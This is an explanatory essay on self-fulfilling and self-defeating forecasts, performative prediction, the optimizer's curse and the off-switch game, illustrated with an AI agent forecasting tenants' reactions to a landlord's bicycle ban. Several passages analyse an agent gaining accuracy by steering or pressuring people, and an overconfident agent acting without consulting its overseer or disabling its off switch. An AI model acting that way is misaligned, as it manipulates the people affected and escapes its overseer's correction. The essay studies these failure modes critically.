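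A forecast is reflexive if announcing or using it changes the behaviour it is about. It is self-fulfilling if the change makes it come true, and self-defeating if the change makes it false. This differs from the Lucas critique, in which people respond to a new rule rather than to a forecast. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives bank runs and traffic jams as examples. Depositors who hear that others will withdraw their money rush to withdraw their own, while drivers who hear that a road will be crowded take a different one.

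The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem made economic forecasting impossible. He thought any forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described, and so make itself wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

### Announcements that come true

Two papers from 1954 showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which can change them. They asked whether a public forecast could still come true, and Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts. All three concluded that an accurate public forecast is possible if the outcome has fixed limits and changes continuously with the forecast, without sudden jumps.

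Suppose the tenants are about to vote on the ban. If the agent announces that 50% will vote yes, 62% will. For each point it adds to the announcement, the yes share falls by 0.3 points, because supporters become complacent. If *a* is the announced share, the actual share is:

$$R(a) = 0.62 - 0.3\,(a - 0.5)$$

An agent that announces 62% will be wrong, because the yes share will then be 0.62 − 0.3 × 0.12 = 58.4%. To find an announcement that comes true, we set *R*(*a*) equal to *a*. This gives 1.3*a* = 0.77, so the agent should announce about 59.2%.

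The same reasoning works for any continuous response. The actual share can't be below an announcement of 0% or above an announcement of 100%. So as the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, the actual share starts at or above it and ends at or below it. Since the actual share changes without jumping, the two must be equal for at least one announcement.

Votes come in whole numbers, so real responses are never perfectly continuous, but this hardly matters with 200 voters. If the agent announced 118 yes votes, the average result would be 118.6, and if it announced 119, the average would be 118.3. Chance variation in individual votes matters more, so the agent would do better to announce a range, such as 110 to 127.

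Finding the accurate announcement is much harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster must know the whole response function, including how much people will believe the announcement. If the tenants take the agent only half as seriously as it assumes, announcing 59.2% will lead to an actual figure of 60.6%. The error is small because the response is weak, and the same misjudgement would cause a larger error if the response were stronger.

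An agent can estimate support for the ban from a poll, but it can learn the 0.3 only by seeing how votes change with different announcements. Research on elections doesn't provide a value it could use instead. In an experiment reported in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects in Minimal-Information Elections* (Fleitas, 1971), poll results alone did not make voters switch. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, attributes moves towards the leading party to mental shortcuts and moves towards the trailing party to concerns about fairness. Both could occur in the same building, which would make even the direction of the overall effect hard to guess.

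A correct public forecast can be harder to make for a market than for a vote. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When every announcement is wrong

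Suppose instead that the tenants care only about which side the agent expects to win. If it announces a yes share above 50%, many yes supporters stay at home and yes gets 45%. If it announces 50% or less, they turn out and yes gets 60%. Neither result falls within the range of announcements that produces it, so no announcement is accurate.

The philosopher Michael Scriven used a jump like this as a counterexample to Simon. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), he points out that a jump is very plausible at 50%, because the predicted winner changes there.

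The jump rules out an accurate announcement only if it is large enough to reverse the result. If complacency only reduced the yes share from 60% to 55%, the agent could announce 55% and be right. A single upward jump can't rule out an accurate announcement, though Scriven suggests that bandwagon effects, where people join the expected winner, cause the same difficulty. If yes gets 40% when the agent predicts defeat and 60% when it predicts victory, the agent can announce either figure and be right, but its choice decides who wins.

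In the case where no single figure would be accurate, the agent could still announce a range of 40% to 65%. That range would be correct however the tenants reacted to it, but the landlord wouldn't know from it whether the ban would pass.

### A person set on defying the forecaster

Keeping a forecast secret seems to solve these problems. Scriven argued that secrecy can fail too. Suppose a tenant called Nadia must either object or accept, and she cares more about proving the agent wrong than about bicycles. She also knows everything the agent knows about her, and she has time to work out what follows from it before she decides. Scriven's argument then goes as follows:

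1. Suppose the agent's information implies that Nadia will object.
2. Nadia has the same information, so she can work out that the agent expects her to object.
3. She therefore accepts, and the forecast is false.
4. If the information had implied that she would accept, she would have objected.

So the agent's information implies either a false forecast or no forecast. The agent might guess correctly, but it would have no good reason to trust its guess.

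Nadia does the opposite of the agent's final forecast, however many times the agent revises it. Reversing the forecast to allow for her defiance doesn't help, because she can work out the reversal too.

Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, even if physics contains no randomness. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found a hidden assumption in his argument. To forecast Nadia's choice, the agent has to work out what she will calculate. She also has to work out what the agent will calculate, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

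Suppose each can finish only by doing more calculation than the other. If the agent has time for 1,000 steps and Nadia has time for 900, the agent finishes, she doesn't, and the forecast can be right. If Nadia has time for 1,100 steps, the agent can't finish its forecast and has to guess. Scriven's argument requires a case in which both finish, and Lewis and Richardson see no reason to think that is possible. They add that the argument's strange conclusion is a good reason to reject the assumption that both can finish.

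Lewis and Richardson also consider a version in which Nadia can postpone her choice until she has finished calculating, however long that takes. This would make her unpredictable, but if she can have unlimited time, so can the agent, and then neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply still allows a weaker conclusion, that for any forecaster there could be someone who can escape its forecasts. It doesn't follow that anyone could escape every possible forecaster. A secret forecast can therefore be right about a defiant person, as long as that person can't reproduce it in time. The agent's private records would help keep its forecast secret. But if the agent relied mainly on a public language model, Nadia could describe herself to the same model and get a similar forecast within seconds.

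Few tenants want to defy a forecast for its own sake. Scriven's argument is more relevant to poker, business and war, where being predictable is a disadvantage.

### Two parties forecasting each other

Morgenstern illustrated this kind of contest with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes is taking a train from London to Dover to escape to the Continent, and Professor Moriarty is chasing him in another train. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If both men get off at the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes. Holmes would prefer Dover, but Moriarty knows that, so perhaps Holmes should choose Canterbury. Moriarty can work that out too, and the reasoning never ends.

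Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann later resolved the problem in their book on game theory by letting each man choose at random. They gave Moriarty 100 points if he catches Holmes, −50 if Holmes escapes from Dover, and 0 if Holmes gets off at Canterbury while Moriarty travels on to Dover. With these values, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60% and Holmes with 40%. Neither can then do better by changing his plan, even if he knows the other's probabilities.

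The best possible forecast of Holmes's choice is therefore 40% for Dover and 60% for Canterbury. It would be well calibrated over many such chases, but it wouldn't tell Moriarty where to get off on this one. (In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past.)

The landlord is in a similar position if he inspects the stairwell on either Tuesday or Thursday and the cyclists try to guess which day. Real cyclists probably wouldn't randomise this carefully, so an agent that assumed they were hyper-rational could miss a habit, such as always clearing the stairs on Tuesdays.

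### Forecasts that change their own data

A forecast can affect people who never hear it when someone else acts on it. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a customer has a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

An AI developer whose forecasts go wrong will usually retrain the model on recent data. With performative predictions, the recent data partly result from the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues describe repeated retraining as:

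$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

In this formula, *θₜ* is the model used in round *t*, *D*(*θₜ*) is the distribution of data that results from using it, and ℓ measures the forecast error. The next model is the one that would have had the smallest average error on those data. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. For example, a public forecast that is accurate after people react to it is stable, because the forecaster has no reason to change it.

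Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Here *ε* is how far the data can move for a given change in the model, *γ* is the error measure's minimum curvature around its best point, and *β* limits how strongly changes in the data or the model affect its slope. Roughly, people's response to the model has to be weak enough for each round of retraining to undo more error than it creates. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

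*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, for squared error and a linear response, plain retraining converges only if the result shifts by less than one point for each point of change in the announced forecast. In the tenants' vote, the result fell by 0.3 points for each point added to the forecast. If the agent always announces the previous result as its next forecast, and chance plays no part, its forecasts will be 62.0%, 58.4%, 59.5% and then 59.2%, which matches the result that follows.

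Now suppose the response is −1.2. An announcement of 55.5% would still be accurate, but each retraining would move the announcement further from it. The successive announcements would be 62.0%, 47.6%, 64.9% and 44.1%.

Hardt also describes a shortcut for this case. When the agent lowered its announcement by 14.4 points, from 62.0% to 47.6%, the result rose by 17.3 points, from 47.6% to 64.9%. Dividing the change in the result by the change in the announcement gives the response, −1.2, from which the agent can calculate that an announcement of 55.5% will come true. This takes only two rounds of voting, but it works only if the response is linear and stays the same. With 200 voters, chance alone typically moves the yes share by about 3.5 points, so the estimate would be rough.

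Another of Hardt's results covers forecasts so self-fulfilling that plain retraining would diverge. If the developer adds a large enough penalty for extreme predictions, retraining converges to predictions proportional to the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model. If the model influences everyone equally strongly, these predictions would still rank people correctly, but their sizes would need correcting.

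*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a weaker definition of stability that allows a forecaster to use a random mixture of models. It guarantees this kind of stability under weaker conditions than in 2020. In the vote with no accurate announcement, the agent could announce just over 50% two thirds of the time and exactly 50% otherwise. The yes share would then average 50% over many votes, so no fixed announcement would have done better on the same results. But each announcement would still be wrong by at least five points, so a landlord who has only one vote to plan for would still not get an accurate forecast.

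A good record with current users may also be misleading. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that affect both the people in their data and everybody else. In the worst case, the people in the data make the forecasts come true while the wider population does the opposite. For example, 20 tenants who use the landlord's app might behave as it forecasts, while the other 180 resent the forecasts and do the opposite.

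### Why a stable forecast can be a bad one

Suppose the agent sends a friendly notice to staircases it expects to be calm and a curt warning to those it expects to be difficult. On every staircase, 10% of tenants would object to the friendly notice and 30% to the warning. If the agent forecasts that 30% of tenants on staircase C will object, it sends the warning, and 30% object. Retraining on this result wouldn't change the forecast, because it was correct. But if the agent had forecast 10%, it would have sent the friendly notice, and that forecast would also have been correct, with fewer tenants annoyed.

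Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because a stable model produces data that never contradict it. The agent could discover its mistake only by sending the friendly notice to some of the staircases it considers difficult. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) similarly proposes using interventions to detect whether predictions affect outcomes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best possible one when people's response is weak and the error measure is well behaved. That result doesn't apply to staircase C, where the response jumps when the agent switches from one notice to the other. "Best" also means only that the forecasts have the smallest error, so a bank could forecast defaults very accurately while causing many of them.

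### Good scores through influence

The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating what they believe, but only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the agent forecasts how likely a tenant is to keep the stairs clear, the landlord tells the tenant the forecast, and a higher forecast makes him more likely to do it. If the agent states a probability *p*, the true probability becomes 0.6 + 0.2*p*. This is adapted from a biased-coin example in Perdomo and colleagues' paper.

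| Stated probability | True probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The honest forecast is 75%, but the agent gets a better score by overstating its confidence. It loses a little accuracy by exaggerating, but gains more because the tenant becomes easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce forecast error: learning, which means fitting people's behaviour as it is, and steering, which means moving people towards behaviour that is easier to forecast. Training that rewards only accuracy can encourage both.

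One remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed when training adjusts the forecast, so the system isn't rewarded for changing what people do. This leads to forecasts that come true once made, as the title of *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* indicates. In the example, the agent would settle on 75%. But this method doesn't ensure that the system picks the better of two self-fulfilling forecasts, such as the 10% and 30% for staircase C.

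A system that can persuade people could have an excellent forecasting record without understanding them. Suppose an agent forecasts that 95% of tenants will accept the ban, then phones everyone who hesitates until they give in. Its forecast may come true even if it had no idea who would have objected or why. That record wouldn't show how well the agent could forecast reactions in a building where it can't phone anyone. The landlord could test its understanding by having it forecast tenants' reactions on every staircase but letting it phone tenants only on some, chosen at random. The forecasts for the other staircases would show how well it predicts people it hasn't influenced.

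### How much can AI systems influence people?

AI systems are now very persuasive in open argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that they changed people's minds more than human experts did. The study covered nearly 20,000 conversations on policy issues, and the AI systems moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). They also got people to give more real money to charity.

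Hidden persuasion in everyday use seems much weaker. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

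Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to argue about politics.

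If effects on tenants were similar, an agent that expected 60% support for the ban when the real figure was 50% couldn't raise support to 60% by dropping hints. It might be able to by talking openly with each tenant, if they agreed to talk. Tadepalli argues more broadly that the persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the real world. A one-point effect on an election would be hard to notice, so the experiment supports his view better than the lack of visible cases does.

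But an agent can influence people without changing their opinions. It could send the notice during the holidays or make the objection form hard to find, and the number of objections would fall even if everyone still hated the ban. The small effect of hidden persuasion is not evidence against this kind of influence.

People also respond to what they know about the forecaster. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested telling people before a conversation that a chatbot intends to persuade them and showing them its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by an estimated two points or more on each of 60 British policy issues. The method pulls the estimates for individual issues towards the average, which makes agreement across all 60 more likely. A simple label had only a small effect.

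A more general warning can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies (3,208 participants in total) in which some people learned that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade and to present one-sided information.

An agent that learned from tenants who thought the landlord was writing to them may therefore overestimate how well its arguments will work once tenants know an AI system wrote them. If the final notice will disclose that an AI system wrote it and what the landlord asked the system to achieve, the trial notice should disclose both too.

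## How a wrong forecast becomes a surprise when a system acts on it

When the agent forecasts how tenants will react to several possible notices and then chooses one, the choice adds its own error. Suppose it drafts ten notices about the bicycle ban. 60% of the tenants would approve of each one, but the agent doesn't know that. Its forecasts are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and it sends the notice with the highest forecast.

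### The optimizer's curse

The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 72% on average, because the largest of ten draws from a bell curve is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and 1.54 × 8 is about 12. Only 60% of the tenants will approve, so the result will fall about 12 points short of the forecast on average. Each forecast was unbiased when the agent made it, but the agent picked the notice whose forecast erred upward the most.

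This effect is known as the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the name to a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. The curse gets worse as the number of options grows:

| Notices compared | Highest forecast, on average | Actual approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 72% | 60% |
| 30 | 76% | 60% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

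A landlord who writes his own notices might compare three drafts, but an AI agent can write and score a hundred in a few minutes. This makes the agent much more exposed to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option with the highest score to be one whose score is too high.

The agent can be well calibrated across all its drafts and still be wrong too often about the one it sends. Suppose it gives each of the ten drafts an 80% range, about 10 points either side of the forecast. Overall, 80% of these ranges will contain the true approval. But the range for the draft it sends will do so only 35% of the time, because that requires all ten forecasts to be less than 10 points too high. The landlord sees the result only for that draft, so the agent will look badly overconfident to him.

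The curse is weaker when some options really are better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values. If the true values are all the same, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error. If neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. (The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) Suppose three notices would win 52%, 60% and 68% approval, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of eight points. The agent would usually send the best notice, but approval would still fall about four points short of the forecast on average.

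If all ten notices are equally good, it doesn't matter which one the agent sends. The harm comes from relying on the 72%. Suppose the landlord will skip the residents' meeting if the agent finds a notice that is forecast to win at least 66% approval. None of the ten would reach 66%, but there is a 92% chance that at least one will be forecast to.

### Shrinking the forecasts

The remedy is to move every forecast towards the average before comparing them. If the true approval of notices varies around an average *m* with a standard deviation of *τ*, and forecasts err with a standard deviation of *σ*, the best estimate for a notice with forecast *f* is:

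$$\text{adjusted forecast} = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(f-m)$$

When all the notices would get 60% approval, *τ* is zero and every adjusted forecast is 60%. Suppose instead that their true approval varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. The fraction is then 16/80, or 0.2, so the agent should keep only a fifth of each forecast's difference from the average. The highest of ten forecasts will average about 74%, which the adjustment reduces to 63%. The chosen notice will also average 63% approval, so the expected disappointment is zero.

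If all the forecasts are equally accurate, shrinking them lowers the agent's expectations without changing which notice it sends. Shrinking can change the choice when some forecasts are more accurate than others. Suppose the agent forecasts 66% for a plain notice of a kind it knows well, with a typical error of 2 points, and 72% for a humorous one, with a typical error of 8 points. Shrinking lowers the forecast for the plain notice to 64.8% and the forecast for the humorous one to 62.4%, so the agent should send the plain one.

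To shrink its forecasts, the agent must know the average, how much notices differ, and how inaccurate its forecasts are. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, calls the solution "rather straightforward", but one reader objects that the right starting belief isn't obvious. The objection is serious for the landlord's agent, which has only 12 replies to earlier notices. A landlord with records from many buildings could estimate all three numbers.

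Shrinking also can't remove an error that all the forecasts share. If the agent overestimates every notice by 10 points because it expects tenants to read to the end, its ten forecasts will average 70%, and shrinking them towards that average will keep the average 10 points too high.

### Why a confident agent doesn't ask

The agent could show the chosen notice to the landlord before sending it. Whether it has reason to do so depends on how sure it is of its choice. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this in a simple game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't certain what that is.

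Suppose there is a 90% chance that the tenants will take the notice well. Sending it is worth 1 if they do and −20 if it causes an uproar, while doing nothing is worth 0. The landlord knows whether he promised the tenants last winter that they could keep their bicycles on the stairs, but the agent doesn't. If he did, the notice will cause an uproar.

- Sending the notice at once is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1.
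- Asking the landlord first is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, because he will stop the notice if it would go badly.

In general, if *U* is the value of the action and *π*(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action with that value, the gain from asking is:

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

The last term is the value of acting at once or of doing nothing, whichever is higher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly, the gain is never negative, and that it is positive when the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In that case, the robot learns from the person's decision and loses nothing by waiting for it.

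An agent that is certain the notice will go well expects a value of 1 whether it sends the notice or asks the landlord first, so it sees no gain in asking. Even a tiny drawback, such as waiting until Monday for an answer, will then make it act alone. The table shows how the gain from asking shrinks as the agent's confidence rises. The last column gives the error rate at which the landlord's judgement stops being worth asking for, if he is as likely to block a good notice as to approve a bad one.

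| Agent's confidence | Value of sending at once | Value of asking | Gain from asking | Landlord's error rate that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 31% |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 99.9% | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

These are the values the agent expects, but if the true probability is 90%, an agent that is 99.9% sure will get −1.1 on average when it acts alone. It may be slow to learn this from experience, since it has a 35% chance of sending ten such notices without causing an uproar.

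The optimizer's curse makes this worse. The agent is considering sending the notice with the highest forecast, so it is likely to be most overconfident when it decides whether to ask. Other sources of overconfidence, such as assuming that neighbours decide independently, have the same effect.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with too little confidence is ineffective because it can't identify which actions are worth proposing. Making an agent as uncertain as possible therefore doesn't solve the problem.

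### When asking fails

One objection to asking the person is that people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. They therefore also study a person who sometimes chooses wrongly, but less often when more is at stake. Such a landlord would hardly ever approve a notice worth −20, so asking him would still be worthwhile even if he blocked quite a few good notices.

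Real landlords may make the opposite mistake and approve bad notices, because after approving 30 harmless ones they may stop reading them. If the landlord approves everything, asking is worth −1.1, the same as sending the notice at once. Even if he never blocks a good notice, asking is better than doing nothing in this example only if he catches more than 55% of the bad ones.

The result can also fail if the agent misjudges the landlord. Suppose he errs 5% of the time, but the agent believes he errs 20% of the time. An agent that is 99% confident in its notice will then not ask him, because the error rate it assumes is above the 17% in the table. Overestimating the landlord is dangerous too. If the agent assumes he knows how the tenants will react, it will treat his approval as proof that the notice is safe, even though he may know less about staircase C than the agent does.

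*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the agent's behaviour easier to predict, but its beliefs about the landlord may still be false.

The original game also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about what is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have reason to disable its off switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. An agent that can question tenants directly has another source, so the game gives less reason to expect that it will wait for the landlord.

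### Google Flu Trends

To tell whether an outcome surprised a system, we need a record of what the system predicted. Google Flu Trends left one. From 2008 to 2015, it used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms, one to two weeks before the official figures came out. It estimated the present rather than the future, but it relied on the assumption that people would keep responding to illness with the same searches.

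*Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* describes two failures of Google Flu Trends at critical times. In 2009, it missed the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic. In the 2012–13 season, it greatly overestimated the number of visits, at one point giving more than double the official figure, and estimated that the peak came three weeks later than it did.

The first failure was partly a version of the optimizer's curse. Google's engineers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 official data points and picked the best matches. With so many candidates, some terms will match by luck or because they follow the seasons. The engineers removed terms about high-school basketball by hand, since basketball is also played in winter, but the system still partly detected winter rather than flu. This contributed to the failure when the H1N1 wave came outside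 the usual season.

The causes of the later overestimates are less certain. News coverage of a bad flu season may have led healthy people to search for symptoms. Google had also started suggesting related searches and possible diagnoses, which probably increased flu searches without any increase in flu. If so, Google had changed the search behaviour that its own system used to estimate flu.

*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) found that a simple rule, repeating the most recent official figure, was more accurate than Google Flu Trends. However, *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* argues that the system's reputation for hubris is probably undeserved, partly because the best-known study of its errors followed an unusually bad season. But a hospital that used the system to plan staffing would have needed it most in unusual seasons.

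### Aaru's forecast of the 2024 election

Aaru is a start-up that simulates populations with AI agents. Chua (2024), in *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*, describes how it created thousands of simulated voters for the 2024 American presidential election from census and other demographic data, then gave them news that people like them might read. In September, according to Semafor's *AI startup Aaru uses chatbots instead of humans for political polls*, the company projected that Kamala Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 percentage points. On 2 November, it gave her a 50.5% chance of winning the election, and two days later it had her ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

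Donald Trump won all four states, the election, and the popular vote, the last by about 1.5 points. Semafor's *AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election* (2024) reports that Aaru got most of its predictions wrong. Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink replied that "a coin flip is a coin flip".

He was right in the case of the overall winner. A forecast of 50.5% for Harris gets a Brier score of 0.255, and the 48.2% that the forecasting site Silver Bulletin gave her on the same day gets 0.232. One election can't distinguish two forecasts that close together. The September projection of the popular vote was a clearer miss, off by almost six points, though some voters may have changed their minds over the next two months.

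Polls of real people also overestimated the Democrats in 2024. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) found that polls included too few Republicans from Republican-leaning areas, overstated Hispanic support for Harris, and underestimated how many people who hadn't voted in 2020 would vote. In *AI polls are fake polls*, Nate Silver of Silver Bulletin argues that a model can estimate what a hard-to-reach voter would say but won't detect a shift in opinion unless someone has asked those voters. This is a plausible explanation for Aaru's miss, but nobody outside the company can check it because Aaru hasn't explained how its model works.

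The company says its models have improved. *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports the company's claim that its simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. The company also tried to predict what Trump and Jerome Powell would do as individuals, but couldn't, even with decades of their public statements.

### AI election calls in 2026

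Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a forecasting site had Claude and ChatGPT write thousands of short scenes a day in which a television presenter announces the winner of a race. Rational Ground's *The AIs Have Started Calling Races. Here’s What They Said* explains that the site treated the share of scenes each candidate won as that candidate's probability of winning. The models always got the date, the race and the candidates' names, and for some scenes they also got the latest polls and fundraising figures.

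Without the polls, both models mostly predicted that the Republican, Ken Paxton, would win the Texas Senate seat. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Democrat, James Talarico, won it. Rational Ground had suggested before the election that the models were relying on history, since Republicans have won such races in Texas for years. A Democratic campaign that had let an AI agent spend its money based on those forecasts might have given up on a seat it could win.

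When the models had the polls, all 24 clear scenes about Texas had Talarico winning. He did win, but one win doesn't justify that certainty, because it is also compatible with the 65% chance in Rational Ground's own forecast. Turning scenes into probabilities may also add to the overconfidence. If a model gives Talarico a slightly better chance of winning and always writes the more likely ending, he will win in every scene.

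Human pollsters made a similar mistake that year. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. In Texas, the miss was about 9 points. Morris attributes most of the error to pollsters' models of who would vote, and the models that relied most on past voting seem to have been the most wrong.

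A system's forecasts alone can raise doubts about its confidence. Foundry DST, a tool that simulates how people in Oklahoma would react to products and candidates, predicted that Mike Mazzei would win 50.7% of the vote in a Republican primary runoff in August 2026. He won 50.28%. But on 9 October, the tool had his Democratic opponent for governor, Cyndi Munson, 9.2 points ahead in one congressional district, with 81% confidence. Three days later, it had Mazzei ahead by just over two points, according to KGOU's *An Oklahoma consulting firm is selling an AI tool* (2026). A swing of 11 points in three days is hard to reconcile with 81% confidence in the first forecast, though opinion may have moved a little in that time.

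None of these systems acted on its forecast by sending a message or spending money. There are few public examples of an AI agent that recorded how it expected people to react, acted, and turned out to be wrong. Agents seldom have to record what they expect, and companies have little reason to publish the failures. Without such a record, nobody can tell afterwards whether an angry response was bad luck, a bad forecast, or something the agent had never considered.

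### A bank that acted on simulated customers

Two field experiments at a bank, with about 330,000 customers in total, gave a more encouraging result. In them, researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman tested digital twins of customers. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes their working paper, which came out in September. The bank wanted customers to take out a credit card or have their salary paid into an account there. Its existing models helped select the customers, and the twins, which used account and spending data, helped choose how to present the offer.

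The new process raised the number of customers who took out a credit card by 6% and the number who moved their salary by 25%, compared with the bank's usual messages. These are relative increases, so if 100 in every 10,000 customers would have moved their salary with the usual messages, 125 would with the new process. The credit-card result was marginally significant, so it could fairly easily be due to chance.

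The trial counted what real customers did, so the optimizer's curse can't have inflated these results as it inflates a forecast for the best-looking message. But the trial can't show how much the twins contributed, because customers in the new process also received more varied messages, and variety alone might have raised the response. A third group that got equally varied messages, assigned at random, would have separated the two explanations. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 authors, which is a reason to have the trial repeated independently.

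Even if the twins caused the whole increase, their forecasts could still have been inaccurate, because a twin can pick the better of two messages while greatly overestimating the response to both. The landlord's agent could be useful in the same way, as long as the landlord doesn't count on getting the 72% approval it forecasts.

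## When relying on a forecast is justified

The bank's digital twins may have been inaccurate and still led to better decisions. The landlord should therefore first work out how wrong a forecast would have to be to change what he ought to choose, and then ask how good the forecast is.

### Where the decision changes

Suppose a notice is worth 10 to the landlord if the tenants accept it and costs him 60 if it provokes a revolt, such as a rent strike. Not sending it is worth 0. If the chance of a revolt is *p*, sending the notice is worth:

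$$10(1-p) - 60p = 10 - 70p$$

Suppose a landlord gains 10 from sending a notice if there is no revolt and loses 60 if there is one. Sending it has a positive expected value only if the chance of a revolt is below 1/7, or about 14%. If an agent forecasts a 10% chance, sending the notice seems to be worth 3. But if the true chance is 20%, sending it is worth −4, and the landlord shouldn't do it. If the loss from a revolt were only 5, the threshold would be 10/15, or 67%, and the same error wouldn't change the decision.

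In general, if acceptance gains *G*, a revolt loses *L*, and the probability of a revolt is *p*, the threshold is *t* = *G*/(*G* + *L*), and sending the notice is worth (*G* + *L*)(*t* − *p*). An error therefore does harm only when the forecast and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold. A forecast close to the threshold needs more evidence because a smaller error can reverse the decision.

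If 20 similar notices had gone out without a revolt, that would be fairly good evidence that the chance of one is below 1 in 7, since a chance that high would produce 20 notices in a row without a revolt less than 5% of the time. But if one in ten of the earlier notices had led to a revolt, the landlord would need a record of about 200 notices for equally strong evidence. If a revolt cost only 5, three notices without one would be enough.

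Higher stakes also justify gathering more evidence, even when the threshold stays the same. Suppose the 10% forecast averages two possibilities, a two in three chance that the true figure is 5% and a one in three chance that it is 20%. Finding out which is true before sending the notice is worth 1.33, because one time in three it saves the landlord an expected loss of 4. If the gain and the loss were ten times as large, the same information would be worth 13.3. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 5, the information would be worth nothing, because he would send the notice either way.

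### Scoring past forecasts

The most direct check is to compare the agent's past forecasts with what happened. This check assumes that the new case resembles the old ones and that the agent hasn't changed. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, warn that providers retrain and update models without notice, so a good record may come from a version that has since been replaced.

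An average score can also hide errors near the threshold. Suppose the agent has made 100 forecasts. For ninety repair notices, it correctly forecast almost no chance of a revolt. For ten bans, it forecast a 10% chance when the true chance was 20%. This adds only 0.001 to its expected Brier score, but it would lead the landlord to announce bans he shouldn't. He should score the bans separately, although ten are too few to distinguish a 10% chance from a 20% chance.

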